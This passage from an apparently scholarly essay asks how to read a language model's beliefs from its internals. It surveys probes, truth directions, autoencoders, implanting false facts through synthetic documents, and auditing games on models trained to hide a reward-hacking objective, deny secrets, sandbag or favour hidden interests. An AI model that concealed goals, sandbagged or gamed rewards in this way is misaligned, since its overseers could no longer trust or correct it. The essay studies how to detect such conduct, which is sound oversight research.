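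So internal structure can be relevant evidence but, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the conclusion relies on the names in the program. If the estimated number in the second program is just called x, the program specifies only that x is low when Bob acts confidently and that Alice calls when x is below 0.5. If x is her chance of winning, she calls in order to lose. But x could also be Bob's chance of having the better hand, in which case she takes his confidence for a bluff and calls in order to win, even though the code is the same.

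To decide between these readings, an interpreter would have to know how x behaves in other cases. Suppose Alice could also see Bob's cards. If seeing a weak hand raised x, then x would be a good candidate for her own chance of winning, and if it lowered x, then x would be a better candidate for Bob's. Lewis's later account assigns contents to inner states in this way, by their typical causes and effects. Facts about internal structure, including a network's unlabeled weights, can therefore exclude many interpretations, but only together with principles about which causes and effects make something a belief or a desire.

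### Several algorithms in one network

Researchers who study networks have met the same problem without mentioning beliefs. Consider a network that has to output 1 if exactly one of two switches, A and B, is up. It has two units in the middle:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1).

The network outputs 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. On one description, h₁ records whether at least one switch is up, h₂ records whether both are, and the output is 1 if the first is true and the second is false. On another, the two units together count the switches that are up, and the output is 1 if the count is one.

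Researchers test such descriptions with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace the activations that are supposed to represent some quantity with those from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the described algorithm predicts. Suppose both switches are up, so that h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. Replacing h₂ with its value from a run with only A up gives 2 − 0 = 2, and the output becomes 1. The first description predicts this, since the activations now represent at least one switch being up, but not both. It also correctly predicts the result of every other swap. The second description passes all its tests too, because it treats the two units as a single quantity, so researchers always replace both together.

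Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common this is. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which have yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They searched in both directions that researchers use. Starting from the network, they found that several circuits could reproduce its behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from candidate algorithms, they found that more than one could match the same network and that one algorithm could match different parts of its activations. The search was exhaustive, so a lack of computing power can't explain the result.

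To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, this is because a layer's activations usually contain enough information to recover the input. A sufficiently powerful mapping can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and translate the result back into activations.

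One experiment tested language models with random, untrained weights on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models could not do the task. But with a flexible enough mapping, they passed 100 percent of the interchange tests for an algorithm that can, so the ability must have come from the mapping.

### Restricting the mapping

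The natural reply is that only some mappings should count. Many researchers allow only linear mappings, which read each variable off the activations as a weighted sum. Sutter and colleagues do not reject such restrictions, but they argue that the tests mean little without some assumption about how networks encode information, and that passing the tests can't establish that assumption.

Linear mappings have some independent justification, because units work with weighted sums and the next layer can immediately use whatever a weighted sum can extract. But later layers can combine several such steps, so a network might use information that no single weighted sum would reveal and that a linear mapping could miss. Aaronson's condition is that a mapping should need less computation than the task it is supposed to find in the network. This is less strict and more plausibly applies to every system,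 but it also rules out fewer interpretations.

Researchers can check a restriction on mappings by trying the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network isn't evidence of anything training produced. This is a good way to reject mappings that are too powerful, but it doesn't pick out a single correct one among those that remain.

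Whether that matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. In the network with two switches, the rival descriptions disagree about the steps but agree that an output of 1 means exactly one switch is up, so for most purposes the choice between them is as harmless as the choice of a temperature scale. An auditor who asks whether a language model knows that its answer is false can also ignore many disagreements about the steps. She has a problem if under some acceptable mappings the model has a state that responds to the falsehood as a belief would, while under others it has only a state that responds to what the user wants to hear. More weights and recordings would not settle which mapping to use, so she would have to defend her choice on other grounds.

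## Reading beliefs from activations

An auditor choosing between several acceptable mappings needs a principle for deciding what a pattern of activations is about. Philosophers of mind have worked on this problem for decades, because it also arises for brain states. Most of their theories rely on two conditions, one about a state's causes and one about its effects. Researchers can now test both in a neural network.

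### Information and use

Millière and Buckner (2026) set out the two conditions in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field. Under the information condition, an inner state represents something only if that thing reliably causes the state. Under the use condition, the system must also rely on the state, so that changing it would change the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state represents. Chalmers writes that the information condition works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use condition works better for those but often allows several interpretations, so theories increasingly combine the two. The combination resembles Lewis's later account, which identifies a belief by its typical causes and effects.

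A state that represents something must be able to be wrong. If a frog's neuron fires at flies and occasionally at a bee, a purely causal theory implies that it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Teleosemantic theories avoid this by appealing to the history of selection. If evolution selected the neuron for detecting flies, then firing at a bee is an error.

Suppose an auditor thinks that certain activations represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She tests the information condition by training a small classifier to predict which it is from the activations alone. For the use condition, she erases that information and checks whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. She can also test for misrepresentation. Suppose the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", and the classifier labels the subject "singular" on that run. If shifting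 the activations towards "plural" makes the model write "are", the model had probably represented the subject wrongly. Millière and Buckner call this evidence defeasible because it presupposes a theory of what those activations are supposed to track.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's content from its vehicle, the inner component that carries it, and adds that a system's attitude to the content is a further matter. For example, a coding assistant might have a state with the content that a certain file is gone. That state could be a belief that the file is gone, a goal of deleting it, or a supposition the assistant is using to work out what would follow.

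### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an inner state needs in order to count as a belief. They look inside the model because they consider its behaviour poor evidence. An experimenter can get a person's honest credence by paying her according to her forecast. If she announces credence x in a claim, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² when the claim is true and 1 − x² when it is false. Someone whose real credence is 0.9 expects 0.91 if she announces 0.9 but only 0.90 if she announces 1, and in general she does best by announcing her real credence. A language model cannot receive the money and might not care about it. The earlier example with lottery tickets has the same problem.

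Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and relies on the mark to work out what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on topics where the model should know the answers, most of the sentences it marks as true are true.
- Coherence: the marks are consistent. They don't change when someone rewords a sentence, they flip when someone negates it, and they extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
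- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marks as it would on beliefs.

Accuracy departs from Lewis's principle of Charity, which allows Karl reasonable errors. Herrmann and Levinstein recognize this, but they choose truth over reasonableness because it is much easier to check whether a model is right about Paris, for example, than to say which falsehoods it should believe after training on most of the internet. They allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for a model trained on specially prepared text.

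Uniformity is also a practical requirement. A model might represent truth differently for each subject, and an auditor would then not know where to look in a new one. The common-sense role of belief does not rule this out, so a model could fail the standard and still have beliefs by Lewis's principles. The standards describe beliefs that somebody could find and read, and a model may have others.

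Herrmann and Levinstein think no single standard is enough. A test of accuracy can include only settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Several of these properties are also coherent. Use is the hardest to test. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If shifting its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, the mark seems to work as a belief would. But true beliefs help both an honest assistant and a deceptive one, and the two write quite different things, so the auditor needs to know the model's goals to know what a belief should lead to.

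### Probes and the Othello board

The most common tool for these tests is the linear probe. It takes the activations h from one place in the network, often for the last token of a sentence, and returns a number between 0 and 1:

σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w·h + b is a weighted sum like the one a unit computes, but with the probe's own weights w and constant b. The function σ turns large positive sums into numbers near 1 and large negative sums into numbers near 0. To build a probe for truth, the auditor runs many true and false sentences through the model and adjusts w and b until the probe's output is near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. The model's weights don't change, and the probe receives only the activations, not the sentences themselves.

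An early success came in 2023, when Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid. Researchers could use probes on the network's activations to determine whether, for example, there was a black disc on the square e4. When they changed those activations to the pattern for a white disc on e4, the network's next move fitted the altered board. The network's success at choosing legal moves also depends on this information, so the activations meet both the information condition and the use condition.

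Othello is an unusually favourable case. The moves determine the position, so researchers know the true state of every square. The network only has to produce legal moves, so they also know what using that information would look like. The results still depend on which concepts the researchers choose. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that labelling the board by black and white gives very different results from labelling it by whose turn it is. Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that the network tracks the board with many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a single consistent method. They also find no evidence that the network plays out future moves to find a winning line. The experiments therefore support ascribing to the network something like beliefs about particular squares, but give less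 support for ascribing a coherent view of the whole game.

### The search for a truth direction

Also in 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, in which they trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were highly accurate on this data, which contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as guessing.

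A toy model with two activations shows how this can happen. The first is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 1 if the names in the sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and −1 if they don't. If no sentence contains "not", the two activations are always equal, and ordinary training will give them equal weight. Suppose w = (2, 2) and b = 0.

| Sentence | h | w·h + b | Probe's output |
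|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | (−1, −1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |

The probe is excellent on the kind of sentence it was trained on and useless on negations, even though the model does represent truth. Adding a few negated sentences to the training set would solve the problem in the toy model, but in the real experiment the probes still failed to generalize after some training on other negated sentences. Another early method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, relied on coherence instead of labelled answers. Levinstein and Herrmann found it fragile too, probably because many properties besides truth are also coherent.

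Later studies had better results. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark assembled new sets of sentences and found directions among the activations that separated true sentences from false ones, more clearly in larger models. Shifting activations along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They also found that the direction could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions, much like the two activations in the toy model. One tracks truth in general and carries over to new topics, and the other is sensitive to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Friedman and Duede count a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues among the work suggesting that many of the early problems can be overcome, but they see no consensus yet on whether language models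 have beliefs.

Friedman and Duede also doubt that a model would be much like a human believer if it rarely relied on its truth direction. The objection seems weak, since Lewis asks only that some state play the role of belief, and a model may have other uses for information about which names belong together. A more serious gap is that Marks and Tegmark mainly measured how models answer when someone asks whether a statement is true. A belief should also influence advice, plans and calculations that don't mention the statement, and Herrmann and Levinstein know of no comprehensive tests of that.

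A probe output of 0.98 means that the activations look like those of true sentences, not that the model is 98 percent sure. Millière and Buckner discuss an argument by Keeling and Street that the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence are all unreliable. For example, the probability of a token is not the probability of a proposition. A model that never doubts that Canberra is the capital of Australia may give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 as its next token because it might begin its answer with "The capital" instead. Lewis's list of attitudes must include a degree for every entry, which these methods don't supply.

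### Concepts and whole propositions

Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody has trained it to find, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a small network trained to reproduce a model's activations after passing them through a very wide middle layer, in which nearly every unit must stay at zero. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to one concept. Chalmers describes an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million such units, of which around 100 were active at any time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning, though Claude itself interpreted them. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

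This is evidence of both information and use, but for a concept, not a belief. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Some units may not even stand for concepts. One such unit was active when the model was sycophantic, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. The method has also become less popular. Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 progress update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave autoencoders a lower priority.

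To get from concepts to propositions, a method has to determine which concepts belong together. Jiahai Feng and colleagues found that a model links a name to a country by giving their activations matching values in a small set of dimensions. Their propositional probes detect the names and countries in a text, then pair them using these matching values. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru, the probes output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Anna, Peru). The probes can combine only the kinds of item they were built for. They also recover the situation the text describes, which the model may represent without believing that the people exist.

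### Translating activations into words

Newer tools turn activations into ordinary words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built one called the Jacobian lens, which *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses to study belief. For each layer, the lens has a table of numbers, J, fitted in advance on a small set of ordinary texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates what they contribute to the last layer. The network's own final step then converts the result into a score for every token. High-scoring tokens are words that the activations push the model towards, even if it never writes them. If "false" scores highly while a model is repeating a claim, the model may be registering that the claim is false.

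Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, both also from 2026, go further and decode activations into free text. A decoded sentence expresses a whole proposition, as Lewis's interpreter wanted, but it may not report something the model believes. Suppose a model reads a story whose hero thinks a bridge is closed, and the decoder outputs "The bridge is closed". The information is present in the activations, but the sentence describes the hero's belief, or the story, and the model may have no opinion about the bridge.

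The translator might also have added some of the sentence's content itself. The experiments with random networks showed that a flexible enough mapping can itself perform the computation that researchers credit to the model. A translator that detects only the topic "bridges in winter" might fill in the rest with a likely guess. The auditor could test for this by changing the activations until the translation becomes "The bridge is open" and then asking the model to plan a route. If the model now plans to cross the bridge, she has evidence that it uses the translated information, which a translation alone can't provide.

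### Beliefs that researchers implant

All of these methods are hard to check because nobody has an independent list of what a model believes. Researchers have tried to get around this by giving a model a belief themselves. Wang and colleagues described one way to do this in 2025, called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that treat a falsehood as true, and researchers then fine-tune another model on them.

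Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with as many ordinary web pages. Some facts were plausible (a golfer had turned down a new league), while others contradicted basic science (gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square). The researchers compared fine-tuning with stating the fact in a persuasive system prompt and with editing single associations directly in the weights.

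They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- Generality: whether the model relies on the fact where nobody has mentioned it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also allow for the extra wear on ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: whether the belief survives pressure. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that stated the fact, and let a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
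- Internal representation: whether probes and autoencoders find the same signs in the activations as they do for things the model really knows.

| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | High, but lower for absurd facts | Low | Unlike genuine knowledge |
| Direct editing of weights | Low | Low | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | High, but lower for absurd facts | High, except for absurd facts | Like genuine knowledge, except for absurd facts |

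A model given the fact in its prompt acted on it in many tasks but often gave it up in an argument. A model fine-tuned on the fact tended to defend it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Models fine-tuned on the absurd facts could treat them as true in one task and false in another. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

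The accuracy standard and Lewis's principle of Charity lead to opposite conclusions about implanted facts. A model trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F is wrong about cakes, which counts against calling its state a belief under the accuracy standard. Under Charity, the same training makes the belief reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein allowed for this exception, and it suggests that Lewis's version of the standard is the right one whenever an auditor knows what a model was trained on.

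These experiments cannot fully calibrate the methods, though. Slocum and colleagues know which falsehood they trained the model on, but their three measures are their only evidence of whether the model came to believe it. The result is still credible because the measures are very different and mostly agree. If the researchers had measured only generality, prompting would have seemed to work as well as fine-tuning, but the other two measures both indicate that it does not.

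Fine-tuning a separate model for every fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to build a single model that believes whatever appears between certain markers in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document, and then tested the model on facts it had never trained on. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

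They then used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. In the original model, these words were much stronger when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. In the new model, the words were about as weak as in a model fine-tuned on that one fact, and no stronger than when a model recalls something true. But the new model was easier to argue out of its facts than the individually fine-tuned models were. So a model may show no internal sign of thinking a claim false and still hold it less firmly than a belief it acquired through fine-tuning.

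The lens result might also be explained by training having made the models less sensitive to falsehoods of any kind, since they showed fewer signs of falsity than the original even for false statements outside the markers. But the new model was still good at telling real places and people from invented ones, an ability that the individually fine-tuned models lost.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source, even in its written reasoning. Its scores improved on most of the tests, but they warn that training against a measure makes that measure harder to trust. Although they define belief as behaving as if a fact were true, they examined the activations because they had just trained the behaviour.

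### How close the methods come to a thought log

Chalmers's basic thought log is a running list of a system's attitudes. He also imagines more ambitious versions that would link each entry to the earlier attitudes that led to it (reason logging) or to the mechanism responsible for it (mechanism logging). He assesses existing methods mainly by whether they can find contents that nobody anticipated, produce whole propositions, and distinguish one attitude from another.

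| Method | Finds unanticipated contents | Produces whole propositions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | No | Yes, one at a time | Results depend on wording |
| Probes | No | Yes, if trained on them | Someone must already know which examples are true |
| Propositional probes | Only new combinations of listed items | Yes | Very limited vocabulary |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Seldom | Concepts come unassembled |
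| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Often misreports the model's reasons |

Researchers used causal tracing, which corrupts and restores activations, to find where GPT-J stores the Eiffel Tower's city. They can also use it to edit what the model says. After such an edit, a model says the tower is in Rome and advises tourists to fly there, but it does not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would make the connection in either direction.

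Chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out in sentences before they answer. It may mention goals and probabilities, which none of the other methods in the table reliably separates from beliefs. But the written reasons are often not the ones that produced the answer, and they leave out a great deal.

Chalmers concludes that no broad and reliable techniques exist yet, and he expects the project to take decades. He wrote this before the translators of 2026, which address two of his complaints because they can produce sentences on topics that nobody listed beforehand. The third complaint remains, because a log that contains "the file is gone" is of little use for safety until someone knows whether it records a belief or a plan. Chalmers adds that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade such a log.

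### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that better tools of this kind will not be enough, because the difference between belief and similar states shows up only across many situations. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Accepting something means treating it as true when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A hiker can plan for rain without expecting any. Acceptance influences what people do, has to be fairly consistent, and occurs across all subjects, so it could meet most of the standards for a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to separate them, and that even designing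 a suitable set of training examples would take research.

Neuroscience offers a parallel. To study how weakly electric fish avoid jamming each other's signals, researchers applied electric fields to the whole fish. They realized that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals too, they discovered a filtering mechanism that their earlier experiments had missed.

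The implanted facts partly fit this argument and partly challenge it. A model that follows its prompt in ordinary tasks but gives up the implanted fact when challenged seems to accept the fact without believing it. Yet Slocum and colleagues' internal measures did distinguish such facts from genuine knowledge, so activations may carry the difference. Slocum and colleagues could interpret that difference, however, only because they had also seen which claims the model would defend. Williams and colleagues likewise argue that a mechanism's inner structure explains something only once researchers have observed how it affects the behavior of the whole system.

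Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour and vary the model's training, prompts, tools and accumulated context. They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had read or debated more about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede say that one can report this result without supposing that the models have beliefs. The study is therefore useful for deciding how to deploy a model, but it doesn't address the question that Lewis's interpreter has to answer.

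Behaviour can also mislead. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and developers can train a model to sound convinced. In those cases the activations may be the only evidence left.

An auditor with white-box access can combine probes with behavioral tests. Suppose she wants to know whether a model believes its answer or merely accepts it. She can offer copies of one saved state a choice between a prize if the answer is right and a ticket that wins the same prize with probability 0.95. A model with a steady credence of 0.9 should take the ticket whether the prize is one point or a thousand. A model that treats the answer as certain only when little is at stake should bet on the answer for one point and take the ticket for a thousand. Raising the penalty for a mistake would not distinguish the two models, because one with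 a steady credence of 0.9 also becomes more careful when the penalty is higher. If a truth probe gave the same reading for both prizes while the model's choice changed, it would be a poor guide to what the model believes.

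## What audits with and without the weights have found

If access to a model's weights makes it easier to find out what the model believes or aims at, auditors with access should be right more often than auditors without it. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they plant a secret, goal or habit in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what was planted can find it.

### A hidden objective

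In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which is getting high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

Four teams are too few to show which kind of evidence matters most, and players can't repeat the game because they learn the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic therefore had AI systems play the same game. Its AI investigator could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internals. In one run, one of these tools led the investigator to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further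 tests confirmed this. A single investigator found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time. The rate rose to 42 percent when many investigators worked in parallel and another program pooled their findings.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. Only the interpretability tools need the weights. The training data is part of the history that even auditors with white-box access typically lack. The game therefore shows that having more of P than the model's behaviour helps, but not how well an auditor would do with the weights alone. The investigator may also succeed less often in other cases, since Anthropic used this game both to develop it and to test it.

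### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared white-box and black-box tools directly. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it.
- One follows an instruction in its prompt that is written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but won't reveal the instruction.
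- One answers questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

The auditor was a smaller language model. It received one exchange with the audited model, usually with the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret.

The most effective tools were black-box. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. A variant has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, these methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they make most likely. These tools also improved the guesses in these two cases, but by less, and almost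 no tool of either kind revealed the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to name its secret without representing it at that moment. This fits Chalmers's proposal that weights encode dispositional attitudes and activations encode occurrent ones. The model's knowledge of the word "gold" is somewhere in its weights, but activations recorded during a refusal may contain no trace of it. The white-box tools helped in most cases when the models were asked ordinary questions that they could answer only by using their secrets. An auditor who records activations therefore also needs to know which questions will make the model use what it knows.

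In an early draft of the study, the white-box tools looked better than they were. The researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models on very few examples, nearly all of them related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

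### Fifty-six models

AuditBench is a much larger set of auditing games. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a tougher method that also penalized confessions. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

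The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target and change the target's system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Without the extra tool, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

The best tools again used only text. In each, a second AI system wrote many varied prompts and collected the target's responses. The auditor won 58.0 percent of the time when the target continued raw text outside any conversation, 53.2 percent when the target wrote the user's messages, and 51.6 percent when the target continued answers that the second system had begun. Without the second system, the same three methods were no better than chat.

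The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The other two steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, in one case a pattern associated with honesty and in the other a pattern associated with confessing. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Training of the target | Average effect of a white-box tool on the success rate |
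|---|---|
| Documents, milder training against confessing | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations, milder training against confessing | Almost none |
| Documents, tougher training against confessing | Down by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations, tougher training against confessing | Down by 3.8 points |

The tools behind these averages performed very differently. Honesty steering lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, while activation oracles and the other kind of steering each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

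Having the target continue raw text worked best on models trained on documents, with a success rate of 86.6 percent after the milder training against confessing. This is probably because they tend to continue text in the style of the documents that described their behaviour. If so, the auditor was recovering part of the training data from the model's outputs.

These tools can be used without examining the weights, but they require control over the exact text the network receives, which a chatbot's users may not have. Someone who has the weights can feed the network any text, so the weights can help an auditor even if she never looks inside the network.

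AuditBench may also favour text-based tools, because the model exhibits each planted behaviour in conversation. A belief or goal that rarely affected the model's outputs would better test what examining its internals can add.

### Evidence that auditors fail to use

One of the 14 behaviours is to criticize proposals for regulating AI. On one version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with autoencoders, which pointed it to concepts such as AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. The internal evidence was useful here but not necessary, since the auditor succeeded in 15 runs with either of two text-based tools.

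In other cases the auditor had good evidence and still failed. Another model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect. Autoencoders detected a closely related concept, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for cheating.

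Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They found that auditors often don't use a tool at all. In one setup, the auditor could have the target continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. Tools can also distract an auditor. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time investigating those. Lewis's interpreter could check every hypothesis against every fact, but an auditor with limited resources has to choose which hypotheses to pursue, so irrelevant evidence can make it less successful. The gap may narrow with auditors more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5.

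People had similar trouble in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a team of auditors had to identify which ones did. Using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also flagged harmless models that the first team had given odd habits to confuse the auditors. After the auditors were allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly, still worse than guessing.

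### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses to ordinary prompts and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the explanation wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

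The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some trials it could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model studied, Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

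The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly described one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect. This is a serious shortcoming for an interpreter who follows Lewis, because she identifies a belief by its causes and effects.

Karvonen and colleagues also explain why the same kinds of tool do better in auditing games. A planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept that nothing in the prompt accounts for, such as "gold" in a conversation about something else, so the auditor only has to look for what doesn't belong. In the programming example, the cause of the mistake was in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

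The study's predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. An auditor with the weights can do both. The causal information may also be in the weights or circuits instead of the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, likewise concludes that current tools of this kind give AI auditors no clear gains, but it relies on Karvonen's work for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

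Planted cases can also make white-box tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. They took 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about when to buy a car, and planted the same rules again with a different training method. The logit lens became better at revealing the rule mostly in models whose general knowledge and conversation had also improved. In a separate set of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Auditors may therefore find an undamaged model easier to read than a damaged one, though a correlation does not show that damage was the cause.

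This and the misleading early results on the secret word mean that success rates from auditing games can be wrong in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues and Cywiński and colleagues both warn that attitudes a model acquires gradually, through long and varied training, may be spread more widely through the network and harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that sandbagging could also be easier to detect if a model had to reason in writing before doing it.

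An auditor can succeed at AuditBench by naming a behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests, without establishing that the model wants Russia to prosper. The researchers trained the model to play a fictional assistant, and its system prompt tells it to be that assistant, so the preference might belong only to the character. Lewis's principles would require an auditor to find out whether the supposed desire explains the model's choices in other circumstances, but the scoring doesn't test this.

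### Internal evidence in system cards

A company that releases a model faces questions whose answers nobody planted. It usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, discuss Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). For both models, Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate states that the models had not put into words, including suspicion of being tested, reasoning about how a grader would score them, and negative emotions.

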